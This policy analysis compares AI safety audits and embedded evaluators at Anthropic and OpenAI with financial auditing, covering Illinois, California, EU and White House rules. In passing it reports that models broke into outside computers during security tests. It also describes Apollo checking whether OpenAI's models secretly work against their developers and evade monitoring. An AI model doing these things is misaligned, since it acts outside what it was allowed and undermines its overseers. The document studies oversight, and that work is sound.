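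In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that both companies' models had recently broken into outside organizations' computers during security tests.

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture, formerly Andersen Consulting, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. There is a similar, older dispute about auditors who sell consulting. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use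 their own money, so they would not risk losing a fee by criticizing Anthropic. They would still need its permission for access.

### What Apollo may report about OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's terms are the clearest documented case of access conditions that limit an evaluator's conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length.

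Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
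- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, but it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that staff switched off a monitoring system for a week. If this is not in the records and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

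Such terms have some justification, because an engineer can be mistaken and some details would help hackers. Letting Apollo point out the gaps is also much better than requiring silence. But in the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, employees exposed more cases than auditors did, so the terms restrict a kind of evidence that has been especially valuable in finance. Nobody will know how much the restriction matters until Apollo reports.

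thezvi considered all four evaluators credible but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

Talking to evaluators may also be risky for staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluations would be less informative, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

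### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first to make them hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The earlier laws rely mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

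The audit rule covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escape control.

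The developer writes the standard that the auditor applies. For example, a company's framework might require staff to give each new model a biology test and hold back any model that scores above 60 percent. The auditor checks whether staff ran the test and obeyed the limit. If the company had set the limit at 90 percent, the auditor would check that instead, and a more dangerous model could pass. The developer must publish its reasons for any important change to its framework, so outsiders can at least see when it changes a limit.

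Under the Illinois law, the developer also picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A developer that dislikes a report can still hire someone else the next year. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the law lets managers choose the auditor and does not ban auditors from consulting for the developers they audit. It is unclear whether a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts as a "financial interest".

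The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid it to take notes or to copy or keep documents. This protects secrets but would leave little for anyone checking the audit later. PCAOB inspectors depend almost entirely on the auditor's files.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any serious departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and explain what kind of information it removed and why. The state receives the redacted copy. The Act is unclear on whether officials can demand the full report. One clause allows the developer to redact the copy it provides on request, while another keeps any unredacted copy the state holds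 out of public records.

The fine for not having an audit, or for breaking the framework, is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, these are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. A team the size of Apollo's would put two person-years into an audit. If an expert's time cost $500,000 a year, that would come to $1 million, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. Bad publicity may therefore be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

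### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CIO Dive described as a framework for outside evaluation and audits. Neither bill requires AI companies to be audited.

From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law to register with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not check their own work, take on a client if business ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or assign staff who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. They must tell the client what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years.

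An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can apply the day after finishing the report. Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year cooling-off rule is stricter, at least for top financial jobs.

The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the registry if the auditor has had a chance to fix the problem. It has no duty to inspect auditors regularly. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board.

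SB 813 allows the state to recognize "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. A verifier may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Verifiers must report every year on their methods, governance and relevant changes in funding. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the system as voluntary and flexible.

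describes the system as voluntary and flexible.

A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft in which a state commission would have written the standards for AI audits, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. Under the final law, the agency instead sets criteria for the verifiers, who propose their own tests and methods.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an even earlier version that would have rewarded companies for getting their models certified. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A certificate would have been valuable even if the verifier had issued it carelessly, much as the old capital rules made an AAA rating valuable to bond sellers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not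 decide it.

### The European rules and the White House accord

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under a code of practice published that year, developers should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

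The Act also lets the European Commission test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which makes it less dependent on evaluators that the developer has chosen. From August 2, 2026, the Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington on September 29. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

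The signatories promised four layers of checks:

- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them

This closely resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley system for company accounts, with its internal controls, outside auditors and audit committees. But the accord does not give the committee the job of hiring the evaluator, and it has no equivalent of the PCAOB. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows that it "may make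 sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

### The rules compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Not specified; normally the audited company | Company, if it wants one | Developer; Commission for its own tests | Company | Company |
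| Who pays | Developer | Not specified; auditor may take reasonable pay | Company, at market rates | Developer, for evaluators it hires | Not stated | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may fund themselves |
| Standard | The Act and the developer's own framework | Recognized industry standards, where they exist | Verifier's methods, under state criteria | The Act and the code | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Agreed case by case |
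| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Auditor's registration details | State criteria for verifiers | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Nothing required | Two reports from Apollo, possibly redacted |
| Who checks the evaluator | Nobody | State agency or accountancy board, after complaints | State agency, which can withdraw recognition | Nobody regularly | Nobody | Nobody |
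| Penalty | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor: removal and referral to the Attorney General | Verifier: loss of recognition | Developer: up to 3 percent of revenue or €15 million | None | None |
| Protection for employees who speak up | Developers' safety staff | Auditors' staff | None | EU whistleblower directive | None | None |

The Illinois Act forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on it. The largest developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and update the person who made the report every month. But the Act does not list evaluators among the people staff may safely report to, so it would not clearly protect an employee in the position that Balesni and Korbak describe. It also sets no fine for retaliation and does not let employees sue under it,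 though another Illinois whistleblower law still applies.

The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects AI developers' employees. AB 1405 adds protection for an auditor's own staff when they report that their firm is breaking the rules, which would have been useful in finance. None of these state laws pays whistleblowers, although the evidence on awards suggests that payment leads to more reports.

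### Proposals that draw on financial auditing

Researchers had proposed ways to organize AI auditing before these laws passed. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho compared audits in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields. They argued that audits alone would not hold AI companies to account and that what audits achieve depends on how governments organize them. They proposed measures including a national system for reporting AI incidents, to show where audits are needed, and a board to oversee auditors.

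Illinois adopted something like the first idea, requiring developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and allowing the public to report them too. No state has created an oversight board like the PCAOB. California's registry is the closest equivalent, but it relies on complaints, which may be rare because only the auditor and its client normally see the work. PCAOB inspectors found deficient audits by reading files that nobody had complained about.

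Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing systems to decide which checks governments should do themselves. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because these tests involve sensitive information and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors could review governance and security, and test models from the outside, under public supervision. They estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

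The Illinois audit fits the private half of this plan, since it mainly concerns procedures. The public half is weak in the United States, where government testing has relied on agreements that companies can leave. Recruiting hundreds of experts would also be hard, because AI companies want the same people.

Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest, the auditor checks continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive it. They suggested the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

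Labels like these would help readers distinguish the report of a four-month visit from that of a permanent inspection, which can otherwise look alike. But a higher level of access does not make an auditor independent, as Arthur Andersen's years of close access to Enron showed.

### How far the comparison with finance holds

Some checks on AI companies resemble audits because they verify what a company has already done, such as whether it ran the tests it promised. Others resemble credit ratings because they are forecasts, such as a conclusion that a model is unlikely to help terrorists. Finance offers much better evidence about how to organize the first kind of check than the second.

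AI also has no equivalent of accounting rules. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these cover how to collect and weigh evidence, and there is no agreed rule on how safe a model must be. Testing methods are weak as well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside test conditions. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

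One reply is that financial audits also came before a settled rulebook. In the 1930s, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but the accounting profession started issuing regular guidance only in 1939. Evaluators can also check many claims without a definition of safety, such as claims about who can copy a model's files or whether a monitoring system was running. The risk is that AI companies will write the rules for their own audits. The White House accord asks them to set standards together, which resembles the self-regulation that Congress ended for auditors in 2002. California's working groups on standards must include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing AI companies.

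AI also has no routine correction like the financial restatement, which reveals bad audits. The nearest equivalent is a serious incident, but Illinois will publish only anonymized, aggregate information about incidents, starting in 2029. Researchers will therefore not be able to match an incident to the auditor who approved the company.

There will also be few incidents by which to judge auditors. Suppose auditors examine five developers a year, and 5 percent of the audits miss a danger that later causes a visible incident. That would mean two or three incidents in ten years, on average. If auditors missed dangers twice as often, there would be about five, but even at the lower rate there is about a one in ten chance of five or more.

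Repeating the tests would give faster evidence, as it did for pollution audits in Gujarat. A company can keep an exact copy of an AI model, and another evaluator can run the same tests on it. This would expose careless or dishonest evaluators but not a poor test, since both teams could get the same reassuring answer and the model could still behave differently in use.

An evaluator also has few possible clients. If one served all six companies that signed the accord and earned equal fees from them, each would provide 16.7 percent of its income. That exceeds the 15 percent at which EU rules require a financial auditor to discuss the threat to its independence. A nonprofit with two clients would be far more dependent. Large firms like Accenture can withstand losing a client, but they are more likely to have other business with it. Mortgage ratings are a worrying precedent, because agencies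 gave better grades to the issuers that brought them the most work.

The best response is to assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them from a central fund, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its AI law, and legislators could use a similar fee to pay evaluators. But there are so few qualified evaluators that random assignment might often mean choosing between two or three, some of whom would have worked with the developer before.

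Timing is a harder problem, because some harms from AI cannot be undone. When a company misstates its accounts, it can correct them and investors can sue, though not all of them will be repaid. Nobody can reverse an attack with a biological weapon, and copies of a stolen model may be impossible to recover. The Illinois audit is annual and need not come before a release, so a company could train and launch a model between audits.

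Audits can still prevent harm if developers behave better because they expect to be audited, as the dirtiest factories did in Gujarat. But those factories faced severe punishment. Under the Illinois law, the maximum penalty is a fine of $3 million per violation, and the state cannot use the law to stop a release.

Checks before and during development suit this danger better than a yearly audit. Government testers can examine a model before its release if the company lets them. Embedded evaluators can watch training as it happens, although Apollo's team is due to leave OpenAI after four months.
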